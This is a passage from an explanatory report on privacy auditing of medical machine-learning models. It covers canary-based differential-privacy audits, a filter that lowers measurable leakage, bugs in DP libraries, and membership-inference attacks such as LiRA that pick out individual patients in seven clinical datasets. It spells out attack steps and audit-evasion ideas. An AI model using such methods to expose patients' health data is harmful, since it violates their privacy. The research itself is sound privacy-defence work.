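The auditor adds a canary, a record chosen to be easy to detect, to the training data. For an image classifier, the canary might be a blank picture or a picture with the wrong label. A model is unlikely to give the wrong label unless it has trained on that picture. The auditor trains many models on a dataset and equally many on the same dataset plus the canary, then measures each model's loss on the canary. If the loss is below a threshold, the auditor guesses that the model trained on the canary. This gives a true-positive rate over the models that had the canary and a false-positive rate over those that did not.

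Differential privacy requires the true-positive rate to be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate plus δ. Turned round, this becomes

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate).

An attack that catches 30% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% implies that ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4. A δ of 10⁻⁵ barely changes this bound. A claim of ε = 1 for this procedure would be false, since at ε = 1 no attack can catch more than about 2.7% of members at that false-positive rate.

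These have to be the true rates, but an auditor has only counts. Suppose the auditor trained 200 models with the canary and flagged 60, and trained 200 without it and flagged 2. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to turn counts into a range of plausible rates, gives a true-positive rate as low as 23.7% and a false-positive rate as high as 3.6%, with 95% confidence in each range. The auditor can then claim only ε ≥ 1.9. With the same percentages from 10,000 models of each kind, the auditor could claim ε ≥ 3.2.

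The number of models also limits how large an ε an audit can prove. An attack that makes no mistakes on 200 models of each kind proves only that ε is at least about 4, and proving that it is at least 8 takes a perfect attack on about 11,000 of each. Training that many models takes a lot of computing. Modi and colleagues trained 400 small models per audit, and each audit used between 5 and 20 high-end graphics processors for 5 to 30 hours.

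Auditors therefore take shortcuts, and Modi and colleagues examine two of them. One is to assume that the attacker must tell apart two bell curves, as in the full-batch calculation in the previous section. A single pair of error rates then determines the whole trade-off curve between them. In the example with 200 models of each kind, the distance between the bell curves would be at least 1.09, which converts to ε ≈ 4.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, two and a half times what the counts support without this assumption. Modi and colleagues prove that the assumption can fail when training uses random batches or when the attacker sees only the final model.

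The other shortcut is to try many thresholds on the same models and report the best result, which may be best partly by chance. When Modi and colleagues chose the threshold on one set of models and measured the attack on another, the bounds for DP-SGD often became 3 to 10 times looser. Several well-known audits that came close to the proven limit used both shortcuts.

### Four positions an attacker can hold

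Auditors vary two things: what the attacker sees, and what the attacker can plant. The table runs from the strongest position to the weakest.

| What the attacker sees | What the attacker can plant | Closest match in health care |
|---|---|---|
| Every update | A gradient of the attacker's choice | A dishonest partner hospital in federated training |
| Every intermediate model | A record | The server that coordinates federated training, a cloud company that hosts training, or an insider who can open saved models |
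| The final weights (hidden-state setting) | A record, or sometimes gradients prepared in advance | Anyone who downloads a published model |
| The model's outputs | A record | A user of an online diagnostic tool |

The strongest attacker in an audit matches real attackers least closely. A partner hospital computes its own updates, so it can send whatever it likes, and it receives the combined model in every round. But it cannot choose the gradient of a patient at another hospital. Auditors give their strongest attacker this power over the target record because the privacy proof covers attackers who have it.

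Seeing the updates is much more realistic. Annamalai and colleagues note that some federated methods disclose intermediate updates by design. *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora's Box of Privacy-Related Risks*, an article by the Radiological Society of North America for its members, reports that attackers can use shared gradients to infer or even reconstruct training data.

Unlike a federated project, a hospital that trains a model on its own computers can limit outsiders to the access described in the last two rows of the table. It can do this by computing all the gradients itself and deleting the intermediate models.

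The term "black-box" can mislead in these papers, because auditors often use it for an attacker who plants a record and then examines the final model, including its weights. In many of these audits, the attack uses only the model's loss on the planted record, so anyone who can read the model's confidence values could carry it out.

### Reaching the proven limit

Research on attackers inside the training process goes back at least to 2019, when Milad Nasr, Reza Shokri and Amir Houmansadr attacked federated learning both as a participant and as the central server. That same year, Bargav Jayaraman and David Evans were the first to measure leakage from models trained with DP-SGD. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues recount in *Beyond Membership* (2025) that these attacks achieved far less than the privacy proof allowed.

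In 2021, Nasr and colleagues closed the gap between measured leakage and the proven limit by giving the attacker more and more power. Their strongest attacker chose the entire training dataset, and the measured leakage then matched the limit, so the proof does not overstate the possible leakage, at least for the attacker it describes. But nobody would train on such a dataset. In the version Pradhan and colleagues describe, every record except the target contributes a gradient of zero, so the model learns nothing useful.

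In 2023 Nasr and colleagues reached the limit with ordinary training data and two training runs instead of thousands. They treated each update as a separate experiment. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) describes the now standard form of the technique. The canary is a gradient rather than an image. It has the maximum length C and is placed entirely on one of the model's weights. After each update, the auditor looks at the noisy sum for that weight, which contains noise and the other records' contributions, plus C if the canary was in the batch. A training run of 10,000 updates gives 10,000 readings, enough to estimate precisely how far apart the bell curves with and without the canary lie. A privacy accountant then calculates the leak of the whole run from the leak per update.

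To get this precision, the auditor has to alter the training program so that it accepts a gradient from outside. Annamalai and colleagues warn that such audits may miss a large class of bugs. If the program computes or clips its real gradients wrongly, an inserted gradient may never pass through the faulty code. The audit would also miss an error in the accountant, because it uses the accountant to add up the updates.

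### Auditing in a single run

Thomas Steinke, Nasr and Matthew Jagielski showed in 2023 how to audit a whole training run by training only once. Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, describe the method as a guessing game:

1. The auditor prepares a large set of canaries, typically thousands, and chooses half of them at random to go into the training data.
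2. The auditor trains one model.
3. The auditor scores every canary, for instance by the model's loss on it.
4. The auditor guesses "in" for the canaries that look most familiar to the model and "out" for those that look least familiar, and makes no guess about the others.

Differential privacy limits how often these guesses can be right. With δ = 0, the chance of a correct guess is at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), the limit on accuracy from the previous section. If 95 of 100 guesses are right, the true accuracy is at least 89.8% with 95% confidence, so ε is at least ln(0.898/0.102), or about 2.2. To show that ε is at least 8 with the same confidence, an auditor would need almost 9,000 guesses without a mistake.

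All the canaries share one model, so they can interfere with each other. Audits that insert gradients usually address this by giving each canary its own weight. Even so, Annamalai and colleagues report that the best one-run audits of DP-SGD, with an attacker who inserts gradients and sees every update, had proved only a lower bound of ε ≈ 4.5 for training with a theoretical ε of 8. This gap limits their use for finding errors. If an audit typically detects a little over half of the true ε, a faulty program could reach a true ε of about 14 before the auditor could tell that it had exceeded 8.

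Later work has tried to get more out of a single training run. Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues sorted the canaries into small groups, put one from each group into training, and had the auditor guess which one. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) relies instead on a proof that the sum of a canary's readings over all updates approximately follows a bell curve. It reports a clear gain over guessing.

Results are much weaker when the auditor can only add images and see the final model. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They created 5,000 canaries and put half of them in a training set of 47,500 images. The usual methods gave an average lower limit of 0.21. They then trained a second network, on images the classifier had never seen, to predict the score each canary would get if the classifier had not trained on it. This raised the limit to 0.25.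 With 5,000 training images, half of them canaries, it rose from 0.39 to 0.50. These figures average the best result from each run after trying many numbers of guesses, so if anything they are too high.

*Detectability without Interference* (2026) found the same difficulty. Its audits of models trained at ε = 1 gave lower bounds close to zero with every canary design, and the results varied a lot from one run to the next. At ε = 10, two of its averages were 0.72 and 0.98.

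### When only the final model is visible

Weak one-run results do not settle how much the final model leaks, because auditors who can do hundreds or thousands of runs get stronger results. In 2024, Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai and Emiliano De Cristofaro let the attacker plant a single record and chose the model's starting weights to suit the attack. Liu and colleagues note that this gave much tighter lower limits on leakage than ordinary starting weights do. In 2025, Tudor Cebere, Aurélien Bellet and Nicolas Papernot let the attacker prepare the canary's gradient for every update in advance and then see only the final weights. Pradhan and colleagues place such a gradient on the weight that changes least during ordinary training, because the canary's repeated pushes stand out most there.

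Experts disagree about how close these audits came to the proven limit. Modi and colleagues count both as nearly tight, meaning that their lower limits are within about 30% of it. The survey by Annamalai, De Cristofaro and three colleagues classes both as not tight. It also marks the 2024 audit as one without random batches, which most private training relies on. It lists only one tight audit of DP-SGD in which the auditor merely adds a record and looks at the final model, and that audit tested logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural network.

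For a hospital that publishes only final weights, the proven ε may therefore overstate the risk, but nobody has shown by how much. The survey suggests that part of the remaining gap may come from the theory, which is still weak for attackers who see only the final weights.

### A filter that hides canaries from current audits

In August 2026, Modi and colleagues asked whether a developer could keep the proven limit while deliberately reducing the leakage that auditors can measure. Their method adds a filter to DP-SGD. Once per pass through the data, the filter scores each record by the largest entry in its gradient, then drops the few highest-scoring records in each class for the rest of training. A canary is an outlier by design, so it tends to have a large gradient and be dropped early.

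This filter does not break the privacy proof, although removing records based on their content could easily do so. A record's score depends only on the record itself and on the current model, which already has noise in it. If one dataset has records scoring 9, 7, 5 and 3, and a neighbouring dataset also contains a canary scoring 10, dropping the top two from each leaves 5 and 3 in the first and 7, 5 and 3 in the second. The datasets still differ by exactly one record, now the ordinary record scoring 7 instead of the canary, so the proof for the next update applies unchanged.

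The filter made a large difference to the audits. The table gives the lower limits measured with three ways of making a canary, for models trained at ε = 10.

| Images | Canary | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Altered to fool the model | 3.03 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits | Wrong label | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Handwritten digits | Built along the data's least variable direction | 3.46 | 0 |
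| Photographs | Altered to fool the model | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Photographs | Wrong label | 0.47 | 0 |
| Photographs | Built along the data's least variable direction | 2.93 | 0 |

The filter discarded 8% of the digits and 10% of the photographs over all of training. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points in 24 of 25 comparisons. In the other, on shopping records at ε = 10, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.1%.

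One reading is that the filtered models do leak less. The model stops learning from an outlier early on, so less of it can be detected at the end of training. Modi and colleagues tried to design a canary that would slip past the filter, but the filter removed it in every attempt, on average within the first 17 of 100 passes. They also checked whether the filter exposed other records instead, and found no leakage comparable to that of a canary without the filter. Finally, they ran an attack that had broken an earlier defence, HAMP, which scrambled the model's confidence values but left its answers intact. The attack uses only the model's answers on 18 flipped or shifted copies of an image. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 28.5% of mislabelled canaries under HAMP and 0.95% under the filter. Both tests were on models trained without noise.

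The audits may instead be too weak. Auditors developed their methods almost entirely against ordinary DP-SGD, and those methods rely on outliers that the filter removes. Separately, Haghifam and colleagues proved that, for noisy averages, attackers with far more outside data can succeed where the usual attacks fail.

Modi and colleagues provide some evidence for this reading. They gave the attacker control of gradients and planted two groups of canaries, 500 of length 1 and 600 of length 5/6 pointing the opposite way. Without the filter, the groups cancel, since 500 × 1 = 600 × 5/6, and the measured ε was 4.43. The filter removed the longer gradients, so the shorter ones were no longer cancelled, and ε rose to 27.26. These figures measure how well hundreds of records can be detected together, so they do not contradict the guarantee of ε = 10 for one record. Modi and colleagues could not get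 the same effect with real inputs in place of gradients, because they could not control the gradients' size throughout training.

The evidence favours the first reading for an outsider who can add a record and sees only the final model, and the second for anyone inside the training process. A hospital should still quote the proven ε, which remains 10 with the filter. Modi and colleagues say that their measure does not formally guarantee protection against future attacks.

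On a version of the digits in which colour marked a majority and a minority within each class, the filter removed minority records disproportionately, and accuracy fell more for the minority. The effect shrank as the minority grew. This problem matters more in medicine than in handwriting recognition, because the records with the largest gradients in a clinical dataset would include patients with unusual-looking disease as well as mislabelled scans.

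### Software that breaks its own guarantee

All of this assumes that the software does what the proof describes. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source differential privacy libraries and found 13 violations. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records every noisy result, then runs it again on a neighbouring dataset and forces each noise step to return the recorded result. If the program is correct, everything after the noise is identical in the two runs, so any difference means that private data has bypassed the noise. The tool also compares the inputs to each noise step in the two runs. If one record changes an input by more than the limit used to set the noise, the noise is too small.

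Some of the bugs would be easy to miss by reading the code:

- SmartNoise clipped extreme values out of a dataset, then calculated its statistics from the original, unclipped data.
- Diffprivlib's linear regression set its noise for a squared variable from the variable's lower limit only. For ages from 0 to 100, it would assume that one person can change the squared term by 0, when the right figure is 10,000, and so add no noise to it.
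- A data generator in Synthcity used a formula for the noise that comes to zero at certain settings.
- MOSTLY AI's data generator could run two noisy calculations on one column, each at the full ε, and charge the budget for one.

Diffprivlib's logistic regression takes its list of possible diagnoses from the training labels. If exactly one patient in the data has a certain rare disease, that disease appears in the model's list because of that patient, and no amount of noise in the weights hides it. Setting the list in advance corrects this fault.

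Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, calculates the expected batch size from the exact number of training records. That number is private if the guarantee is meant to hide whether any one record is present. The leak shrinks as the dataset grows, but it violates the guarantee for small datasets. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years before Cebere and colleagues ran their audit, and it was still there when they did.

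The audit found no violations in several other libraries, including TensorFlow Privacy, JAX Privacy and the tested parts of Google's library. A clean result proves little, since the tool only tests the datasets and program paths that someone has chosen. But the tool takes little computation and can identify the faulty step, which an attack on a finished model cannot do. Near and Darais's advice to prefer well-tested libraries still makes sense, provided the libraries have actually been tested.

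### Shuffled batches

A program without bugs can also have the wrong ε if its developers calculated the privacy budget for a different procedure from the one it runs. For example, Modi and colleagues say it is common practice to apply the formula for independent sampling to the shuffled batches mentioned in the previous section.

The formula for ε assumes that batches are sampled independently, which can leave a record out of training by chance. If a record has a 1% chance of entering each of 100 batches, it is left out of all of them 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). An attacker who sees no trace of the record then can't tell whether it was absent from the dataset or just never drawn. Shuffled batches remove this uncertainty because they use every record exactly once per pass, but the calculated ε still includes it as privacy protection.

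A developer can report ε honestly in three ways. The training program can actually sample batches at random, as Modi and colleagues did in their experiments. The developer can instead claim no privacy benefit from random batches, which gives a valid but much larger ε. The third option is a newer scheme that assigns each record at random to one of a fixed number of batches and then cycles through the batches. According to Annamalai and colleagues, a tight analysis of this scheme exists for at least one definition of neighbouring datasets.

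### Hiding a diagnosis takes more than hiding a patient

Developers and users can also misread a correct guarantee. Most libraries, including Opacus, calculate ε for adding or removing one record, which limits how well an attacker can tell whether a patient's record was in the training data. Pradhan and colleagues examined an attacker who already knows the record was included and wants to learn its contents. This attacker tries to distinguish, for example, a dataset that labels the patient "HIV positive" from one that labels the same patient "HIV negative", so the two datasets differ by replacing one record. Braun and colleagues' test was an attack of this kind, and it could tell patients from healthy participants in a breast cancer study almost without error.

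The guarantee is weaker for replacing a record than for adding or removing one. Adding or removing a record shifts the sum of gradients by at most C, but replacing it with one whose gradient points the opposite way can shift the sum by up to 2C, which doubles the distance between the two bell curves. For the training run in the previous section, where the distance was 1, this raises ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ from about 4.4 to about 10. An attacker who would otherwise guess correctly 50% of the time can then be right up to 84% of the time, compared with 69% when a record is added or removed.

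For any procedure, a guarantee of (ε, δ) for adding or removing a record implies one of (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) for replacing a record. At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε = 16 and δ = 0.03, which is almost no guarantee. Pradhan and colleagues recommend calculating the replacement budget directly for DP-SGD, which gives a much better figure.

To measure the difference, they took an image model already trained on a large public collection and trained only its final layer on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. For each audit they trained 2,500 models, half with a target record and half with a substitute. When batches contained a large share of the data, the measured leakage exceeded the ε calculated for adding or removing a record, even when the attacker could only swap one input and saw only the final model. The leakage stayed within the ε calculated for replacing a record, so the mathematics held, but the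 add-or-remove guarantee was the wrong choice for this purpose.

The attack became weaker as batches shrank and as training went on. On a network trained from scratch on 50,000 shopping records, inserting gradients produced leakage above the add-or-remove limit, but swapping an input did not. The attack was stronger with a small set of sensitive records, a publicly available starting model and large batches. Pradhan and colleagues note that developers often choose this combination because private training from scratch needs more sensitive data than they have, and because large batches improve accuracy at a given ε.

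## A patient-by-patient audit of seven clinical datasets

The audits in the previous section planted artificial records in the training data to find out how much a procedure can leak. Knolle and colleagues instead measured how exposed each patient's data was in diagnostic models trained without differential privacy on seven clinical datasets. Attacks that did little better than guessing across a whole dataset picked out a few of its patients almost without error.

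Their study appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. Three months earlier, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) had reviewed 13 well-known membership attacks in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* and judged them a weak threat under realistic conditions. Much of the disagreement depends on what the attacker already knows and whether they are targeting one person or many.

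### Seven datasets, 200 models each

All seven datasets are available to researchers. The table gives the number of records left after Knolle and colleagues removed unsuitable ones. The last column gives the AUC of each model's diagnoses on new patients, which shows that the models were useful but doesn't measure privacy.

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the model predicts | Diagnostic AUC |
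|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays, Stanford) | 224,313 | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions | 0.892 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays, Boston) | 377,110 | 65,379 | The same 14 conditions | 0.851 |
| EMBED (mammograms, Atlanta) | 360,159 | 19,429 | Breast density | 0.936 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k (skin photographs) | 16,523 | Unknown | Benign growth, malignant growth or neither | 0.872 |
| FairVision (images of the retina) | 28,542 | 28,542 | Seven categories of eye health | 0.817 |
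| PTB-XL (electrocardiograms) | 21,799 | 18,869 | Five groups of heart findings | 0.916 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED (emergency visits, Boston) | 418,007 | 201,213 | Admission to hospital | 0.815 |

For each dataset, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 networks of about 1.5 million weights, each on all the records of a random half of the patients. Each patient's records were therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from the rest, so the researchers could use the same 200 models to test every patient. In early trials they had split the data by record instead of by patient, which made patients with several similar records look safer than they were. A model trained without one of a patient's X-rays had often trained on another, so it was already confident about both.

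Knolle and colleagues tuned the models for diagnostic performance and kept the version of each that did best on unseen data, which limits overfitting. The results came within a few percentage points of published ones. But the models were unrealistic because each was trained on only half of the available data and, to save computing time, on images of just 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 900 hours, or a little over five weeks, on one high-end graphics processor.

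### The likelihood-ratio attack

Knolle and colleagues used the likelihood-ratio attack, the standard way of comparing a model's confidence in a record with that of reference models. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published the best-known version, LiRA, in 2022. It works as follows:

1. The attacker gathers data similar to the target model's and trains many reference models, half of them with the target record and half without it.
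2. The attacker gives the record to every reference model and notes the probability p of the correct label.
3. The attacker converts each p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). This stretches out the values near 100%, so that 97% becomes 3.5 and 99.9% becomes 6.9, and the results roughly follow a bell curve.
4. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that did not.
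5. The attacker gives the record to the target model and divides the height of the first curve at the observed value by the height of the second. A large ratio points to membership.

Suppose an unusual X-ray has average log-odds of 2.0 (a confidence of 88%) in models that never trained on it and 3.5 (97%) in models that did, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. If the target model's confidence is 97%, that result is about 78 times as likely if the model trained on the X-ray as if it didn't. For an ordinary X-ray with averages of 3.4 and 3.5 and the same standard deviation, a confidence of 97% is about equally likely either way, so the attacker learns almost nothing.

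LiRA usually uses between 32 and 256 reference models. Its offline variant takes less computation. It uses only models trained without the record and checks whether the target model's confidence is unusually high for a non-member. RMIA, a 2024 method, can work with one to four reference models because it also compares the target model's confidence on the record with its confidence on other, similar records.

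### One score for each patient

Knolle and colleagues had about 100 models of each kind for every record, so they could calculate how well the attack would do without running it. If the log-odds follow two bell curves with means μ_in and μ_out and standard deviations σ_in and σ_out, the attack on that record has

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out)/√(σ_in² + σ_out²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The unusual X-ray in the example has an AUC of 0.98 and the ordinary one 0.56.

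An attacker who detects any one of a patient's records has detected the patient, so each patient's score is the highest among their records. This score applies to an attacker who holds the patient's most revealing image, and an attacker with a different image will do worse.

With 100 models of each kind, the score's standard error is about 0.04 for a record that leaks nothing and under 0.02 for one with an AUC of 0.95. A patient's score is the highest among their images, which biases it upward. The average patient in the mammogram data has more than 18 images, and if the errors were independent, 18 images that leaked nothing would typically give a patient score of about 0.57. This makes moderate patient scores less reliable, but random error of this size cannot produce a 0.95.

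Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, found a larger problem. An outside attacker does not know who else was in the training data, so the two bell curves should be as wide as if every model had trained on a fresh set of patients. In an audit like this one, any two models share about half of their training records, which makes the models too similar, the curves too narrow and the AUC too high. By sampling theory, the variance is multiplied by 1 − N/N₊, where N is the number of training records and N₊ is the size of the pool they come from. When each model trains on half the pool, this factor is 0.5, so the correction multiplies the number inside Φ by √0.5. A reported AUC of 0.95 becomes 0.88, and a reported 0.99 becomes 0.95.

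Jälkö and colleagues confirmed the bias on 100 tissue-image records and 100 census records. On the census data, the simple correction tended to overshoot because some of the variation between models comes from the randomness of training, not from the choice of records. For a patient with a reported score of 0.95, the true value is probably between 0.88 and 0.95. Jälkö and colleagues still think a per-record AUC captures the worst individual risk well.

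Another objection is that the audit may understate some patients' risk. A hospital releases one model trained on one dataset, and a record's risk depends heavily on the other records in that dataset. *Lost in the Averages* (2024) reports that averaging over many random datasets, as Knolle and colleagues did, wrongly classifies a substantial number of records as low-risk. A patient with a rare tumour may be hidden in the random halves that include three similar cases but stand out in those that include none.

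### Near-chance averages and near-certain patients

Knolle and colleagues also ran LiRA in the usual way, pooling the attack's scores for all records. The AUC was always close to 0.5, which is what guessing would give. The patient scores, however, show that most people in each dataset face little risk and a small group faces a great deal. In an interview for Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Moritz Knolle said that "privacy that only works on average has little meaning".

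The size of the exposed group depends strongly on the model. On the skin photographs, Knolle and colleagues trained a series of larger networks and counted the images with an AUC of at least 0.95. The vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, had already trained on more than 14 million ordinary photographs.

| Network | Images at AUC 0.95 or more | Approximate number |
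|---|---|---|
| Small residual network | None | 0 |
| Larger residual network | 1 in 10,000 | 1 or 2 |
| Vision transformer, 64 × 64 pixels | 1 in 1,000 | 17 |
| The same transformer, 128 × 128 pixels | 1 in 10 | 1,650 |

A developer could not simply stay with the small network, because the last one in the table was also much better at diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues attribute the rise in risk to model capacity, but the last increase in risk, a hundredfold one, came from giving the same transformer more detailed images. They also lacked the computing power to tune each network, so they reused the small one's settings. Settings chosen for 1.5 million weights may let a far larger network fit its training images too closely, so a well-tuned transformer might expose fewer people. On the CheXpert X-rays, the exposed group also grew with network size, though from a lower level, and the transformers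 were worse at diagnosis than the residual networks.

The skin dataset has no patient identifiers, so each photograph counts as a separate patient. The photographs come from two public dermatology atlases, so the attack harms nobody here, but it could harm a clinic's patients if the clinic trained the same kind of network on their data.

### Who the most exposed patients are

Knolle and colleagues then compared the highest-scoring 1% of records in a dataset with the dataset as a whole. Among emergency visits, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared in this top 1% at more than twice the expected rate (+126%). Records of Black patients were over-represented by 31% and those of patients with cancer by 18%.

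The differences were largest in the mammograms. The models were trained only to predict breast density and were not given tumour labels. Even so, images with findings suspicious of cancer appeared in the top 1% at 12.8 times the expected rate (over-represented by 1,179%), which means about 13% of them were in the top 1%. Extremely dense breasts were over-represented by 755% and almost entirely fatty ones by 90%. All of these images were unusual, because most women in the dataset had unremarkable mammograms and breasts of middling density, and models memorise unusual records.

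Group size explains part of the pattern. Nearly all the strongly over-represented groups contributed less than 20% of their dataset's records, but the correlation between size and risk was only weak to moderate. The comparison does not adjust for other differences between groups. Knolle and colleagues suspect, for example, that differences in breast density account for the racial differences they found in the mammogram data. Because the percentages are based on ranking patients by risk, a patient in the top 1% may still run only a modest risk in a dataset where the attack rarely works.

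The disparity could do harm even if the risks are modest. Diagnostic models often perform worse for minority groups because they were trained on fewer of those groups' records. Knolle and colleagues worry that people who get less accurate diagnoses and less privacy will become less willing to contribute data, which would make the next model worse for them.

### Attacks with fewer resources

Knolle and colleagues also tested how well an attacker could do with fewer resources than LiRA requires. To avoid training any models, they attacked two chest X-ray models from the public software library TorchXRayVision, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. Their only reference model came from the same library and was trained on PadChest, a third X-ray collection. They took 25,000 images each from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. For each model, images from the dataset it was trained on were the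 members and images from the other dataset were the non-members. RMIA reached an AUC of 0.61 against the CheXpert model and 0.65 against the MIMIC-CXR model, and it ran without a graphics processor.

These figures measure any effect of the hospital as well as memorisation. All the members came from one hospital and all the non-members from another, and a model may be more confident about images from the hospital it learned from, whether or not it trained on them. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not comparable with those of the standard test, but argue that a real attacker would face the same mixture of sources. That is true, but an attacker who holds a patient's X-ray usually knows which hospital took it, so they would learn nothing new from identifying the hospital. Testing the model on CheXpert images left out of its training would separate the two effects.

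In a second test, the attacker had only part of the target's record. For the emergency models, Knolle and colleagues set all but 20 of the 64 measurements to zero, keeping the patient's age, sex, vital signs, pain score, urgency rating and main complaints, which an outsider might plausibly get. For the electrocardiograms, they kept either one of the 12 leads (lead I, roughly the signal that a smartwatch records) or a short stretch of time. The attack generally became weaker, but some patients still had high scores in both cases.

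### The argument that the threat is weak

Jebreel and colleagues argue that a membership attack is a real threat to privacy only if it meets five conditions at once:

- **Disclosure.** The training data must cover an entire population. People who match what the attacker knows about the target must not differ in the secret the attacker is after, and the attacker's knowledge must be plausible.
- **No overfitting.** The model's accuracy on its training data is at most 10 percentage points higher than on new data.
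- **Competitiveness.** The model's accuracy is within 5% of the best published result, since nobody would deploy a much worse one.
- **Reliability.** The attack finds some members with almost no false positives, and at least 95% of the people it flags are members when 10% of the candidates are.
- **Cost.** The attacker can afford it. An attack that needs two or more additional models counts as expensive.

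None of the 61 combinations of an attack and a dataset checked from the research literature met all the conditions. Of the 37 with enough information to judge overfitting, 27 used overfitted models. Only 16 of the 61 were reliable when training-set members made up 10% of the records tested. Eight of the 13 attacks, including LiRA, required a lot of computation.

This review's findings reflect the limits of earlier experiments as much as those of the attacks. An attack that researchers tried only on a poor model may or may not work on a good one. Knolle and colleagues' models are much closer to what a hospital would use, and their results, published too late for the review, show that some patients remain exposed. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) also tested better models in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* and found that LiRA lost most of its power. With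 256 reference models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 10.3% of the training photographs when a model was trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual research manner. Stronger measures against overfitting cut this to 2.7%. Starting from a network already trained on a large public collection cut it to 0.5%, while accuracy on new photographs rose from 93.6% to 97%.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the skin photographs, where a network that was also pretrained exposed one image in ten. Jebreel and Sánchez report pooled rates, which could hide a small group of exposed images, and Knolle and colleagues used untuned settings, which could have increased the number of exposed images. Neither is certain to explain the whole gap. A clinic that fine-tunes a public network therefore cannot assume that pretraining protects its patients.

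The strongest part of the review is its reliability condition, which rests on a simple formula. If a share p of the candidates are members, the share of flagged people who really are members, called the precision, is

precision = p × true-positive rate / (p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate).

Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 people, of whom 10% are members of the training set, with an attack that has a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack flags 100 of the 10,000 members and 90 of the 90,000 others. Its precision is 100/190, or about 53%, so nearly half of the people it flags are not members. If only 1% of the candidates were members, precision would be about 9%.

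Being flagged multiplies the odds of membership by the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate, which is 10 in this example. When 10% of the candidates are members, a precision of 95% requires a ratio of at least 171.

Real attackers also have trouble hitting a target false-positive rate, because they must choose the threshold on their own reference models. When Jebreel and Sánchez aimed for 0.001% on the CIFAR-10 model with stronger measures against overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033%. Precision averaged 91% when 10% of the records were members and 67% when 1% were, and it varied widely between target models.

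### Does the cohort have to be complete?

Jebreel and colleagues see a paradox in membership attacks. If the training data cover only part of a population, the target can plausibly deny being in them, because the attacker may have detected somebody else with the same known characteristics. If the data cover everyone, as a national census does, membership is already known.

This holds for an attacker who knows only a few facts. If the attacker knows a woman's age and postcode, and three women in the city match, one of whom is in an HIV study, the attacker can't tell whether she is the one in the study. But the attacker in Knolle and colleagues' main experiments holds the record itself, an X-ray or a full set of blood results that nobody else is likely to share. If that record was in the training data of the immunotherapy model, the person has or had cancer, because everyone in the data did.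 This is true even though millions of other cancer patients are missing from the data. The data would need to be complete only if the attacker wanted to conclude that someone absent from it is healthy.

The review nearly concedes this. It describes a cohort whose members all share one condition as a dataset with a single confidential value, and it gives HIV and cancer as examples where confirming membership would reveal a person's health information. A requirement that excludes such cohorts because they are incomplete is too strict for medicine.

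The paradox is more persuasive for the datasets that Knolle and colleagues attacked, because none of the seven consists only of patients with one disease. Someone who learns that an X-ray was in CheXpert learns that the patient had an X-ray at Stanford, which was probably clear from the file. The harms that Knolle and colleagues describe, such as an insurer charging a former cancer patient more, depend on a narrower cohort in which membership reveals the diagnosis. They measured the risk on broad hospital data and did not attack a model trained on such a cohort. It is reasonable to extend their results to disease cohorts, which usually have fewer patients, so that each record has more influence, but someone should test this.

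### What the attacker already believes

Jebreel and colleagues call their 10% share of members conservative, since most training sets are a tiny part of a population. But an attacker targeting one person often knows enough to start with a higher probability. Suppose a man tells coworkers that he took part in a study at a hospital running five studies, one of them on cancer. His employer starts with a 20% belief that he was in the cancer study. An attack with a ratio of 10 raises this to 71%, and one with a ratio of 200 raises it to 98%.

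Better prior knowledge does not always make the attack more harmful, though. Everyone in a cancer cohort has cancer, so an attacker who is 60% sure that someone is in the cohort must already be at least 60% sure that the person has cancer. The attack can then confirm a suspicion but reveals little. The most serious disclosures happen when the attacker starts with little idea of the person's health, but in those cases the low base rate makes a positive result less reliable.

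Even then, a flag can reveal enough to cause harm. Suppose 5% of an insurer's applicants have or have had cancer, and one in 100 of these is in the training data. The chance that a given applicant is a member is then one in 2,000. If an attack with a true-positive rate of 58% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags the applicant, the chance of membership rises to only 22%, but the chance that the applicant has or had cancer rises from 5% to 26%. A court would reject this as proof, and it falls short of the 95% standard, but an insurer sets prices by probabilities and could use it. Jebreel and colleagues accept that such inferences may provide leads for further investigation, and argue that the person can still deny them. But people may never find out why their premium is high, as in an example Knolle gives in MCML's *Study Reveals Privacy Risks in Medical AI* (2026), a news release from the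 Munich Center for Machine Learning, and so may have no chance to deny the inference.

### Average error rates and a single target

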